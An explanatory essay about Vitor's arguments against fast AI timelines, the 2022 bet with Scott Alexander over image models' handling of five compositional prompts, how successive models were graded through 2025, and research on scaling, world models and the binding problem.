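# Vitor's arguments against fast AI timelines and high estimates of AI catastrophe on Astral Codex Ten

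## What Vitor claimed in June 2022, and how Scott Alexander replied

Astral Codex Ten is a blog by the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander, the successor to his earlier blog Slate Star Codex. It covers medicine, philosophy, forecasting, artificial intelligence and other subjects. Alexander often answers readers in the comments or writes a later post about an objection. Vitor is the account name of one of these readers. In June 2022 Vitor disputed Alexander's expectation that the errors of a new image generator would soon disappear, and the two bet $100 on it. Alexander won the bet three years later. Their disagreement depended on what current AI systems lack and on whether making them bigger would supply it. Vitor has also argued on the blog against short AI timelines, meaning forecasts that AI will transform the economy and society within years, and against high estimates of the probability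 that AI causes a catastrophe.

### The stained-glass windows

The image generator was DALL-E 2, which the company OpenAI had announced in April 2022. A user typed a description, called a prompt, and got back ten pictures. On 30 May Alexander published *A Guide To Asking Robots To Design Stained Glass Windows* on Astral Codex Ten. He had used a friend's access to try to design a set of windows showing the virtues of rationality. Charles Darwin studying finches came out well, but Alexander had trouble with the window for scholarship. He wanted it to show Alexandra Elbakyan, who founded the free research-paper site Sci-Hub, standing in a library with the site's mascot, a raven with a key in its mouth. He got a woman who looked to him like a Goth version of Hermione Granger. The stained glass appeared as a window in the library wall instead of as the style of the picture, and none of the ravens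 held a key. When he changed "library" to "bookshelves", the quality dropped sharply. When he replaced Elbakyan with Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician, the pictures were full of lace collars.

Alexander concluded that every object in a prompt affected everything else in the scene. Adding a moose to a stained-glass window of the astronomer Tycho Brahe made the image look less like stained glass, and changing the moose to a reindeer put Brahe in a red suit and a red and white cap. Each word seemed to add whatever usually accompanied it in the training images.

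He did not think these problems showed a limit of the technology. "My guess is a slightly better language model would solve most of them," he wrote. By "language model" he meant the part of the system that converts the prompt into numbers that steer the drawing. He thought letting users supply a sample picture would solve the rest. He also thought some larger models might already have fixed the errors, and he expected the errors to go away within a few months of research. A commenter made a similar point about Imagen, Google's newer generator, whose published examples matched adjectives to the right nouns much more reliably. Google had not opened Imagen to the public, so nobody in the thread could check.

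The missing ability is called compositionality. *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the methods behind these systems, defines it roughly as understanding or constructing wholes in terms of their parts. In the library picture, the woman, bird, key and books are easy, but the picture is right only if the bird is on the woman's shoulder and the key is in the bird's mouth. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that later helped to judge the bet, compared DALL-E 2 to a "bag-of-words" model, one that registers which words occur but ignores their order. Such a model would treat "a woman with a raven on her shoulder" and "a raven with a woman on her shoulder" as the same request.

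The comparison is a little too harsh. Alexander also tried a prompt for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right and a green table underneath. According to Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022), DALL-E 2 put the sphere on top of the cube more often than expected by chance, but did not reliably put the other objects where they belonged.

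### Vitor's argument

Vitor's short comment opens by asking why Alexander was so confident. Vitor argued that DALL-E 2 made its errors because it could not handle meaning in ways that require "an actual internal world model", and called this "the very heart of the issue". A world model is an internal representation of objects and how they relate, as opposed to a record of which words and images occur together. Anyone who has one knows that a raven has a beak, that a beak can grip a key, and that a bird on a shoulder is a separate animal from the person underneath. On Vitor's account, DALL-E 2 sometimes drew figures that were half woman and half raven because it had no such representation, and a slightly better language model would not fix that.

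This is an inference about mechanism from pictures that more than one mechanism could produce. A system that represents objects decently would draw the same monsters if the component that reads the prompt scrambled the sentence first, which is close to what Alexander suspected. Partial skill can also look like no skill. If a prompt contains four relations and a system gets each one right half the time, independently, it will get all four right in only one picture in sixteen, and a batch of ten pictures will contain no successes slightly more than half the time.

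Vitor also argued that language models failed in the same way: "They only produce good results when the human asks for something vague". Vitor's examples of vague requests were poetry and fanciful stories without much internal logic. This is a good point, because a request for a dreamlike poem has far more acceptable answers than a request for a particular bird on a particular shoulder, so a system that has only learned which words go together can easily produce one. If Vitor is right, the examples that made these systems famous were a biased sample of what they could do, and the whole family of systems had the same fault.

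Other readers debated the same question a few days later. One argued on Astral Codex Ten that people reason with an internal model of the world, while GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, can only predict which word is likely to come next. GPT would therefore fail, the reader argued, on any situation nobody had written about, such as stirring a drink with a cigarette. But Alexander had just published a GPT-3 answer about that situation, in which the ash made the lemonade more bitter and the drinker poured it away. Another reader objected to the principle, arguing that knowing a system takes in and puts out words is not enough to tell what it represents in between.

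Vitor's boldest claim was that "Truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me." An AI-complete problem is one that only a system with general, human-level intelligence can solve. Computer scientists coined the term by analogy with "NP-complete", which describes a class of problems where an efficient solution to one would yield efficient solutions to all. If prompts like the raven and the key are AI-complete, any image generator that masters them must have general, human-level intelligence.

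That goes well beyond the claim about world models. A narrow system could represent space and objects well enough to place a bird on a shoulder and still be useless at medicine or contract law. One reader in the original thread took this middle position, agreeing that image generators would need a better world model, probably a three-dimensional one, but doubting that the problem was AI-complete. The word "truly" is also vague, because it gives no way to recognise a true solution. Vitor offered to bet and asked for ideas on how to turn the disagreement into a test with a definite outcome.

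Some sceptics in the thread were much harsher than Vitor. One insisted at length that neural networks are a programming shortcut that only fakes its results, and that companies restricted access so that outsiders would not find out. Vitor's comment contains no such claims, and it doesn't use the phrase "stochastic parrot", a common jibe for a system that recombines text without understanding it. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) uses the phrase to sum up commenters' objections in general, then quotes Vitor as an example.

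### The hundred trillion parameters

Vitor's remaining argument was about Alexander's record as a forecaster. He wrote that Alexander had "naively" said two years earlier that GPT-like models would have 100 trillion parameters by 2022, and that Alexander was being "equally naive" again.

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and their count is a common measure of the model's size. Scaling means improving a model by increasing its parameters, training data and computation without changing its basic design. The idea had become prominent in 2020 with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, up from 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. Gwern puts the increase at 117-fold in *Scaling Hypothesis*. Gwern is a pseudonymous writer on AI and an influential advocate of the view that scaling explains most of the field's progress. Alexander wrote in June 2020 that GPT-3 contained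 no revolutionary advance and was "just much bigger" than its predecessor, in a post also released as a podcast episode, Metacast's *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* (2020).

Alexander made the prediction in a comment under that post. He expected parameter counts to grow about 570-fold, from 175 billion to 100 trillion, in about two years. This was less wild than it sounds, because GPT-3 came some fifteen months after GPT-2, and another two years of growth at that pace would have overshot 100 trillion.

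Alexander defended himself in the Astral Codex Ten thread. He said that his prediction had been for "about" two years, that he had called it irresponsible when he made it, and that language models with 10 trillion parameters now existed. Such a model would be 57 times the size of GPT-3 and a tenth of the predicted size. He would not be surprised to see 100 trillion parameters while "about two years" was still a fair description, though he thought it less likely since Chinchilla. Chinchilla, which Google's DeepMind laboratory described in March 2022, had only 70 billion parameters but outperformed models several times larger because DeepMind had trained it on far more text. Developers who accepted this result had less reason to increase parameter counts.

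Vitor had not heard of any 10-trillion-parameter model and asked for a link, conceding that such a model would put the prediction "into 'too close for comfort' range". Vitor then asked about it on DSL (Data Secrets Lox, a forum popular with readers of Alexander's blogs). In the comment accepting the bet, Vitor said the parameter counts made these models look more impressive than they were, because "they're not dense networks like GPT".

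A dense network uses every parameter to process every word, while a sparse one uses only a small share of them. In the usual sparse design, the mixture of experts, parts of the network are divided into many sub-networks called experts, and a small routing component sends each word through only one or two. A model with 10 trillion parameters split equally among 100 experts, with each word passing through one, would use 100 billion parameters per word, fewer than GPT-3. The total parameter count indicates how much the model can store, but it is a poor guide to how much computation goes into each word. Sparse models take little compute to train for their nominal size, and nobody expects one to perform like a dense model with the same parameter count.

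Vitor was right about the number. The largest dense language model that any company had described by June 2022 was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. That is about three times the size of GPT-3, whereas Alexander had forecast 570 times. It is less clear how much this should have counted against his forecast about images, which was about what models would be able to do rather than how large a model companies would build. Chinchilla was recent evidence that ability could improve while size stayed the same or shrank.

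### Alexander's case from earlier failures

Alexander's main reply was also about track records, but those of the sceptics. He told Vitor that newer models lacked almost all the flaws in GPT-3 that people had called "AGI-complete" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, so the term means the same as AI-complete). His example was GPT-3's inability to do most mathematics correctly, and he concluded that "you really do just need scale."

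Alexander made the case at length on 7 June in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, which quotes Vitor and then turns to Marcus, who had published lists of simple questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong. Alexander described a cycle in which a company releases an impressive model, and a critic finds trivial tasks it fails and concludes that they require true intelligence. A bigger model of the same kind then does those tasks, and the critic finds harder ones. To test this, Alexander gave Marcus's old questions, word for word, to the newest version of GPT-3. He also tried a similar question for each, to rule out that OpenAI had manually added answers to the published ones.

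Alexander started with nine questions that GPT-2 had failed. When a prompt described putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, GPT-2 had given the total as five, and the new model gave three. GPT-2 had written that someone who grew up on Mykonos speaks fluent Creole, and the new model wrote Greek. Alexander scored the new model between five and seven out of nine, depending on how strictly one judged the answers. He then tried six questions that the original GPT-3 had failed. In a story about a glass of cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, the original GPT-3 had the drinker die, while the new model had the drinker take a sip to see whether the taste had suffered. He gave the new model four and a half out of six, including half a point for a story about a lawyer who wears a bathing suit to court.

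Alexander blamed some of the remaining errors on the questions. The new model described a person from Trenton, New Jersey, as speaking fluent Spanish, which Marcus would have marked wrong. Alexander pointed out that Americans do not tell each other, in English, that they speak fluent English, so someone from Trenton who mentions being fluent in a language probably means Spanish. When he asked what the first language of someone from Trenton would most likely be, the model answered English. His explanation is persuasive for the Trenton question, but it also shows how much the model's answers depended on wording. A critic could fairly reply that a person with a world model copes with clumsy wording.

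Alexander's argument against Vitor is purely inductive. It shows that people who inferred a missing faculty from a list of blunders had a poor record of predicting which blunders would last, and Vitor's comment had the same form. It doesn't address whether DALL-E 2 had a world model. Alexander acknowledged the argument's limits. If someone improved ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, so that it no longer greeted people in the middle of a conversation, it would still have nothing like human intelligence, and Marcus might be right that GPT was at least one scientific revolution away from human intelligence. Alexander called himself "a dumb pattern-matcher" who expected the future to resemble the past. He therefore expected OpenAI to release a DALL-E 3 within a year or two that would be much larger but otherwise basically the same, and that would solve all these problems.

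The evidence for scale in particular has a weakness. Alexander called the newest GPT-3 "bigger", but Marcus referred to it as InstructGPT, OpenAI's name for versions of GPT-3 that it had trained further on human demonstrations and ratings. Some of the improvement may have come from that training. In a reply quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), Marcus granted that a correct answer on any given example had become more likely, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but denied that the underlying problem had gone away. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, the psychologist Steven Pinker also doubted that each larger GPT would avoid the blunders of the last because, like Vitor, he thought huge training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a world model. Alexander's pattern of newer models solving problems that older ones had failed held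 for at least one more round. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reports that OpenAI's next major model succeeded on 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed.

The dispute was friendly, although it began with Vitor calling Alexander naive. Vitor assured him that the comment was no insult and that the challenge came "in the spirit of adversarial collaboration", a practice in which people who disagree design a test together. Alexander let Vitor choose the stake and gave himself until 2025, much longer than the few months he had first mentioned. He first offered to bet on a single picture, the woman with the raven and the key. Vitor wanted a day or two to consider whether that "really addresses the core issue for me", then agreed if the test covered several equally complex prompts, with objects that had their own properties and interacted with each other.

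## The bet: its terms, its judges and its result

Vitor's condition that the test cover several prompts turned Alexander's single picture into five, of which a model had to get three right. Astral Codex Ten gives the terms in full. On 1 June 2025 Alexander would pick the best image model then in existence, as long as he or Vitor had access to it or could persuade somebody who did. They would ask it for:

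1. in stained glass, a woman in a library who has a raven on her shoulder, with a key in the raven's mouth
2. in oils, "a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat"
3. as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
4. as a 3D render, "an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick"
5. as pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

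The model would produce ten images per prompt, as DALL-E 2 did. It would pass a prompt if at least one of the ten had the scene "correct in every particular", and Alexander would win if it passed three prompts. The loser would pay $100, and Alexander would announce the result on the blog either way. Vitor agreed to let Gwern, an advocate of scaling, settle any disagreement between them.

Most of the prompts put an object where it does not usually go. In June 2022, DALL-E 2 tended to put these objects in their usual places, with top hats on men, lipstick on people and bells around necks. It put the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox, and one picture showed a half-fox, half-astronaut creature. Alexander gave DALL-E 2 a score of 0/5, refusing credit for a farmer who stood in front of a cathedral instead of inside one.

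Several people graded newer models on the same list over the next three years.

| Date | Model | Grader | Prompts passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | none | 0/5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | cat, llama, farmer | 3/5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | cat | 1/5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | cat, farmer | 2/5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | cat, llama, farmer | 3/5 |
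| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | the person who posted the images | all but the raven | 4/5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern | all | 5/5 |

### How often a model had to be right

Allowing ten tries per prompt makes the "correct in every particular" standard much easier to meet. If, for illustration, each image has an independent 5% chance of being entirely right, all ten images for a prompt will fail with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The model then has a 40% chance of passing each prompt and a 32% chance of passing at least three of the five, which wins the bet. If each image has a 20% chance of being right, the model has an 89% chance of passing each prompt and a 99% chance of winning.

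In practice, the images don't succeed or fail independently, because a model that cannot put a hat on a cat will fail all ten times, and some prompts are harder than others. Still, three correct pictures out of fifty could have been enough to win the bet. One reader asked in 2022 why the terms didn't require nine correct images out of ten, since a system could meet the actual terms by accident. The complaint is fair if the question is whether a model has understood the prompt, because a person who understands "a cat wearing a top hat" doesn't put the hat on the man nine times out of ten.

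### Victory after three months

In September 2022 Alexander announced on Astral Codex Ten that he had already won. People with access had helped him run the prompts through several new models. Stable Diffusion, an open model from Stability AI, got 0/5. Google's Parti got 2/5, with a third prompt right only in the eleventh image. Google's Imagen got 3/5, by Alexander's count, for the cat, the llama and the basketball. Google had announced Imagen in May, before the bet, and Alexander reasoned that image models had probably been good enough to win all along. It had just taken him three months to get someone at Google to run the prompts.

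Google did not let Imagen draw people, so the prompts used robots instead. Many readers objected that this made the test easier. Men in pictures often wear top hats and robots rarely do, so a model is less likely to put the cat's hat on a robot by mistake. One reader gave the robot version of the cat prompt to DALL-E 2 and got the hat on the robot in all eight images, so the change was not enough for that model to pass. Another used DALL-E mini, a much weaker free generator, and stated in a separate sentence that the cat was wearing the hat. Two of nine images were correct with a robot and none with a man, because all nine men wore the hat themselves. Nine images are too few to measure the effect, but the objection had some merit.

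Readers also could not find the farmer, since none of the robots had overalls, a pitchfork or anything else agricultural. Alexander had pointed to one with a little hat and argued that the robot requirement, which was not in the original bet, had complicated the prompt. He thought Imagen would have drawn farmers as well as it drew robots if he had asked only for a farmer, but nobody had run that prompt. When someone protested that farmers can look like anything, another reader answered that the word "farmer" in the prompt would then mean nothing. The llama pictures were doubtful too. One had a vaguely bell-shaped object near the animal's rump, and in another the clearest bell was in the robot's hand.

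Two of the prompts are grammatically ambiguous. The top hat could be on the man, and the lipstick could be on the astronaut. Several readers were reminded of Groucho Marx's joke about shooting an elephant in his pyjamas. Alexander told a reader in 2025 that he had meant the wording to be unambiguous and did not think grammar was the obstacle. He thought image generators drifted towards plausible pictures, in which humans wear the lipstick. The ambiguity still worked against him, because the bet required the less natural picture and a model that drew the more natural one failed the prompt.

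One reader also raised a statistical objection, comparing testing several models and reporting the best to drawing extra images from a single model. In the 5% illustration, three such models tested separately would have a 69% chance of producing at least one winner. The terms let Alexander choose the model, so he was allowed to try several, but another reader suggested that he should then have run Imagen again on its own and counted only the new images.

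Vitor, commenting under the post, rejected the farmer and the llama, which left Imagen with one pass. Vitor had some sympathy for the robot substitution but suspected that robots carried fewer associations than humans, and that viewers would forgive odd anatomy in a robot, such as a ball held in a way no human hand could hold it. Vitor suggested agreeing on new prompts, and regretted having let one good image in ten count as a pass but didn't ask to change that rule. The pictures had shifted Vitor's expectations a fair amount but not the underlying view. Vitor refused to concede, while admitting to a feeling of "just dragging out the inevitable for a few months". That was too pessimistic, because by Alexander's count no model reached three passes again for more than two years.

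### Surge's evaluation

The argument grew until Edwin Chen of Surge AI offered to have his company's professional raters look at the pictures. The company's article on the bet partly advertised this service, but the raters were neutral and examined the pictures far more closely than anyone had before. The article gave the stake as $3,000, although the terms set it at $100.

Surge first showed raters the images and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox. The robot and the cat seemed to be on a stage or a countertop, not in a factory. The raven was on the robot's head, and raters thought the object that should have been a key in the bird's mouth was a cane, an umbrella or a doughnut in the robot's hand. Nobody guessed a farmer or a cathedral. Surge presented this exercise as a bit of fun, and these omissions are weak evidence, since people describing a picture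 leave out much of what they see. Surge also had raters draw their own robot farmers in cathedrals, to show what a satisfactory answer might look like.

In the more informative direct test, ten raters judged whether each image accurately represented its prompt. Only the cat prompt clearly passed, with nine raters accepting its best picture and seven accepting two others. The raters split five to five on the best llama picture. Some doubted that the globe near the llama's rump was a bell, or that it was attached to the llama. The library, fox and farmer prompts failed outright, although Surge said lipstick might be visible in a sharper copy of the fox picture.

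Surge then had 20 raters compare Imagen's pictures with DALL-E 2's for the same prompts, without telling them which model had made which. The raters preferred Imagen for the library, the llama and, narrowly, the cat, and DALL-E 2 for the fox and, narrowly, the farmer. Some who favoured DALL-E 2 for the farmer pointed out that it had at least put plants in the background. The raters were judging which pictures were better, whereas the bet depended on whether pictures were correct. Even so, their split preferences fit poorly with Alexander's scoring, under which DALL-E 2 had failed every prompt and Imagen had won the bet. Surge concluded that the bet should stay open, though Chen expected future models to get the five prompts right soon.

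Alexander accepted the verdict and agreed to wait until June 2025. Gary Marcus had meanwhile published his own criticism of the victory post.

### The forecasts and the next two years

Alexander's annual prediction contest then asked whether an image model would win the bet by the end of 2023, with Chen as the grader. Users of prediction markets, where people trade on the outcomes of events, put the chance at 62%. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community prediction from 85 forecasters was 90% for *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022).

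In January 2024 Chen's team tested DALL-E 3 and the commercial generator Midjourney, and DALL-E 3 did better. It could draw humans, so the team could finally use the original prompts. Chen passed the cat and the farmer. The llama still had no bell on its tail, and the raven had no key in its mouth. One fox had lipstick, but the astronaut was not quite holding it. DALL-E 3 therefore scored 2/5, one short of passing, and the forecasts resolved to "no". Some of the people who had bet on "yes" were furious with Chen. His standard was strict, but it followed the terms, and the forecasters knew when they made their predictions that he had already cut a 3/5 score to 1/5. They had been too optimistic about how soon a model would satisfy him.

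The DALL-E 3 that Alexander had predicted in 2022 had thus arrived on time, but it solved only two of the five prompts.

The case was less clear by December 2024, when someone posted pictures from Google's Imagen 3, with at most four per prompt. The poster counted four passes, all but the raven. Alexander counted three, because he could see no lipstick on the fox. Either score would have met the terms if the date had been right. Alexander tried to reach Chen for a ruling but got no reply, so he decided to wait for the bet to end. After September 2022, he had good reason not to declare victory based on his own scoring again.

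### The result

On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts through GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that then produced ChatGPT's images. Astral Codex Ten reported that all five images were right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won. The basketball looked rather orange, but Gwern was willing to call it red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

Readers found faults in these pictures too. The black lines in the stained glass did not always join as strips of lead would, the fox had no proper snout, and little besides pipes and a wheel identified the factory. The reader with the longest list of faults still gave 4/5, and the one who questioned the factory agreed that Alexander had won. GPT-4o had used only one of its ten allowed tries at each prompt, a much stronger performance than the terms required. Alexander himself wrote that the judges now seemed right to have dismissed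 the earlier models, which had got some pictures right "by coincidence".

A more serious worry was that the prompts had been public for three years, so OpenAI could have trained on them, either deliberately or by scraping the discussion. Alexander doubted that the bet was important enough for anyone to train a model to win it, and said the models did about as well on other prompts of the same difficulty. One reader proposed an undersea version of the astronaut and the fox, a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit in eyeshadow, and Alexander posted a picture of it that the reader found convincing. Other readers reported similar successes with their own prompts. This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, although secret prompts, which one reader suggested for future bets, would have ruled it out from the start.

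Vitor conceded the bet in the comments, then complained about how Alexander had handled it. In 2022 Alexander had declared victory without asking whether Vitor agreed. Vitor woke up one day to find hundreds of comments treating the bet as over, and felt too much social pressure to push back hard. When Alexander withdrew the claim, he apologised to several well-known people but never to Vitor. Vitor had expected to be treated as a peer and instead felt like "a prop" for producing blog posts, though he did not think Alexander had meant any harm.

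Vitor also disputed the claim in Alexander's 2025 post that the two had agreed robots could stand in for humans. He wrote that Alexander had made the substitution without any agreement. Alexander's own post from September 2022 supports Vitor, since it calls the robots a "not-in-the-original-bet demand". The dispute no longer affected the result, because GPT-4o drew humans.

In the comment, Vitor admitted having been too pessimistic about progress, "but not by a lot". Vitor thought the terms had pointed in the right direction but the examples were a bit too easy, and argued that a two-year bet would have ended in Vitor's favor. That is likely, because Chen's last grading before June 2024 gave a score of 2/5 to DALL-E 3, and the first claim that a later model had passed came that September.

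Vitor still regarded compositionality as one of the main weaknesses of current AI, but disavowed "stochastic parrot" theories. In a new example, Vitor had given Claude, Anthropic's language model, a script and asked it to add a small feature. Claude found the right places to change and explained each change well, but the script it returned was about half the length of the original and did not run. It had missed the unstated part of the request, which was to leave everything else alone. Vitor wrote that better prompts or tools might fix that case, but the same kind of failure could then appear somewhere else, where nobody had trained it away by hand. In Vitor's view, AI was quickly becoming more useful because companies were refining abilities it already had, but progress on the fundamentals was slowing and "truly solving the issue" was still very far off.

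## What the result does and does not show about scaling

Vitor conceded the bet but not the opinion behind it. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the five prompts tested, because the 2022 comment made several claims and the result bears on each differently.

### Whether the problem was AI-complete

GPT-4o drew all five scenes, though it clearly lacked general, human-level intelligence. One reader on Astral Codex Ten noted that it drew clocks and watches at ten past ten whatever time the prompt gave, and sometimes mixed up left and right. If Vitor meant that drawing the five scenes was itself an AI-complete problem, he was wrong.

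Vitor's words better fit a looser reading, in which the prompts were a small sample from a much larger problem, and a system could pass the sample and still fail most of the rest. In the 2022 comment, Vitor wrote of "truly solving this issue", and the issue was understanding meaning in general. Vitor also hesitated over a test with one picture because it might miss the core of the disagreement, and in 2025 described the agreed terms as "in the correct direction", which is how people talk about a proxy.

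Vitor's loss should still lower confidence in the claim of AI-completeness, even though the bet tested only a proxy. He bet at even money, so he presumably thought image models would probably still be failing these prompts after three years. Suppose someone in 2022 gave AI-completeness a 50% chance, and thought a narrow system had a 20% chance of passing the five prompts if the larger problem was AI-complete and an 80% chance if it was not. After Vitor's loss, Bayes' theorem puts the chance of AI-completeness at (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 20%. Someone who had thought the prompts easy from the start would change their estimate less, but Vitor called them a bit too easy only "in retrospect".

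One reader argued that neither side needed to change its mind much, since the first clear pass came so close to the deadline. That is fair if the question is how fast image models improve, but it doesn't support the claim about AI-completeness, which predicted that narrow systems would not pass at all.

### Size or design

Alexander had told Vitor that "you really do just need scale". The changes between DALL-E 2 and GPT-4o were messier than that.

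DALL-E 2 read prompts through CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP learned by picking the right caption out of a large random batch. It seldom needed word order to do this, because a batch containing "a woman with a raven on her shoulder" almost never contains the same sentence with the woman and the raven swapped. Google's Imagen instead used T5, a language model trained on text alone, and Google's researchers found that enlarging this text encoder improved the pictures more than enlarging the part that generates the image. Both sides can cite this result, one because a larger encoder improved the pictures, and the other because Google had first switched to a different kind of encoder.

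The training captions changed too. Captions on the web are short and rarely mention where things are, so for DALL-E 3 OpenAI had another model write long descriptions of the training pictures. A caption that says the hat is on the cat gives the model information about position that "funny cat" leaves out.

GPT-4o also generates images differently from DALL-E 2, which used diffusion. Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture emerges. OpenAI describes GPT-4o's image generation as autoregressive, meaning that the model produces a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the prompt and the pieces before it. The same model also handles text. Some readers on Astral Codex Ten credited the large improvement in accuracy to the move away from diffusion, and others credited the merging of text and images. One wished that OpenAI would explain how the system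 works.

The models presumably grew as well, although OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size. The history of the series gives little support to the idea that size alone improved the pictures. DALL-E 2 produced much better pictures than the original DALL-E, although its image-generating network had 3.5 billion parameters and the original had 12 billion.

The bet compared the best product of 2022 with the best product of 2025, so it cannot show how much each of these changes contributed. Measuring that would require training one design at several sizes and several designs at one size. This ambiguity is a bigger problem for Alexander than for Vitor's other critics. The result weakens the claim that only general intelligence could do the job, however the engineers achieved it, but it supports "you really do just need scale" only if size accounts for most of the improvement. Alexander's first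 guess, that a better language model would fix most of the errors, fits the history better than his later slogan.

In *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) held the design fixed and varied the scale. They used a multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network, and made-up tasks they could control completely. Each task combined a few modules from a fixed stock. Choosing three modules from sixteen gives 560 combinations, and the modules could also have different weights, so there were far more possible tasks. The network received an input and a description of the task and had to produce the right output. The researchers tested it on combinations they had kept out of training.

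With enough training tasks, larger networks did better on combinations they had never seen, even though a larger network also has more room to memorise. With 16 modules and three per task, the networks scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on unseen combinations, where 1 is perfect, across six ways of describing the task, including instructions in words and worked examples. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. The researchers also proved that a network can approximate any family of tasks of this kind with a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules, whereas memorising every combination would take exponentially many.

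The result depended on what the training tasks covered. Networks did worse if a module never appeared in training, if one group of modules never appeared together with the others, or if a few modules were rare. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, also made better use of additional tasks than multilayer perceptrons did. The study removes one reason for doubting that scale could ever produce compositionality, but it doesn't show that scale did so in GPT-4o. Redhardt and colleagues acknowledged that nobody understands the process that generates real photographs and captions well enough to say which training set covers it. They also cited earlier work in which large models' performance gap between familiar and new combinations did not close with size.

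### World models and deeper patterns

Vitor's central premise was that DALL-E 2 failed because it lacked a world model. This relies on a contrast between matching patterns and understanding, but in the 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argued that the two are not fundamentally different. A system moves from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and when its patterns are as deep as those humans can match, "we call that 'real understanding'". He made an exception for a kind of mental agency that humans still had much more of, but thought this too was a difference of degree.

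If he is right, he and Vitor could agree that DALL-E 2 had no real world model and disagree only about whether more training would produce one. The thesis is hard to disprove because almost any success can be attributed to patterns that have become deep enough, and almost any failure to patterns that have not yet. Evidence against it would have to be a kind of failure that persisted while other abilities improved.

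Alexander offered a candidate himself. He asked GPT-4o for a picture of a fox wearing lipstick, holding a red basketball under its arm and reading a newspaper with a headline about the bet, with a raven on its shoulder holding a key in its mouth. The model wrote the headline legibly but put the raven on a "shoulder" almost an arm's length from the fox's neck. Alexander suggested that the model was like a person who hears a long request once and has to keep it all in working memory. He compared this to arithmetic, where he said that models, much like people, could multiply two-digit numbers "in their head" but not three-digit ones. He expected the problem to go away when models could plan, draw one part, check it against the prompt and continue. He admitted that he could not prove any of this, and that it was odd to blame memory when the model could access the prompt throughout.

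Readers on Astral Codex Ten offered rough evidence. One told o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, to plan carefully before drawing five of Marcus's difficult examples, and it got three right at the first attempt. That favours Alexander's explanation, though five pictures are very few. Another reader ran the fox prompt through FLUX, a 2024 image model that processes prompts with a version of T5 from 2019, and reported a perfect picture on the first try. A third found that FLUX failed nearly all of the five original prompts, which are easier, so single pictures vary too much to settle the matter.

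The clocks are harder for Alexander to explain. "A clock showing 3:20" is too short a request to strain memory, and GPT-4o got it wrong because nearly every clock in its training pictures shows about ten past ten. One reader asked ChatGPT to write code that would draw the watch instead. The hands were still wrong, but they were no longer at ten past ten, and Claude's code drew the time more or less correctly. The reader concluded that the image generator had failed at drawing, not comprehension. *Scale leads to compositional generalization* finds that rare modules hurt performance, which suggests a similar diagnosis.

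Alexander had also conceded that a smart human can follow an arbitrarily complicated prompt. Several readers disagreed, arguing that a person given 10,000 words of interlocking instructions would surely make a mistake. Others replied that a person with time, preliminary sketches and an eraser could work through them. A model that draws in one pass should probably be compared with a person who also has to draw in one pass.

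Psychologists have studied a similar limit in human vision, which they call the binding problem. The brain has to keep the colour, shape and position of each object attached to that object and not to its neighbour. People who see a green square and a red circle for an instant sometimes report a red square. They avoid such errors by attending to objects one at a time. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, presented in 2024 by Campbell, Rane and colleagues, tested whether the models of that time had the same difficulty.

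In one experiment, GPT-4o and three other models had to say whether a picture contained a particular object. When the target was the only green shape among red ones, they were always right, even with 50 distractors. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so that only the combination of color and shape identified it, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number of objects grew. Four image generators, including DALL-E 3, drew the requested number of animals or foods accurately up to about five and did much worse from six onwards. People can take in four to six objects at a glance without counting.

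The researchers then varied how easily features could be confused. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle can lead a model to report a yellow X that isn't there. Both the models that described pictures and those that drew them made more errors when a scene contained more such trios. Separating the objects helped GPT-4v, an earlier OpenAI model, whose score on a puzzle about matching pairs of shapes rose from 91% to 99% when each pair came in its own image.

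Campbell and colleagues' conclusion reverses Vitor's inference. A system that stored "red square" and "green circle" as indivisible units could not mix up their colours and shapes. Such errors require separate representations of each colour and shape, as a compositional system has, and a poor method of tracking which belong together. By this reasoning, a creature that is half fox and half astronaut is evidence that the model represents features separately but failed to track which belonged to the fox and which to the astronaut. The argument doesn't cover every error in the bet, since lipstick on the astronaut may only reflect how often people wear lipstick. It is also another inference from behaviour, because the companies gave the researchers no access to the models' internals.

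In a more direct test in *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, Redhardt and colleagues gave four open image models 27 families of prompts, such as a panda with melons for eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt, and had another model judge the pictures. They also tried to identify the components of each prompt from the image model's internal activity, using a simple linear formula. Families in which this worked better also had higher success rates, and the relation accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation, depending on the model. A model that represents the panda, the melons and the shirt separately is more than a bag of words, but it is still less than a world model, which would also represent how such things behave.

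### Marcus's objection and the image models of 2026

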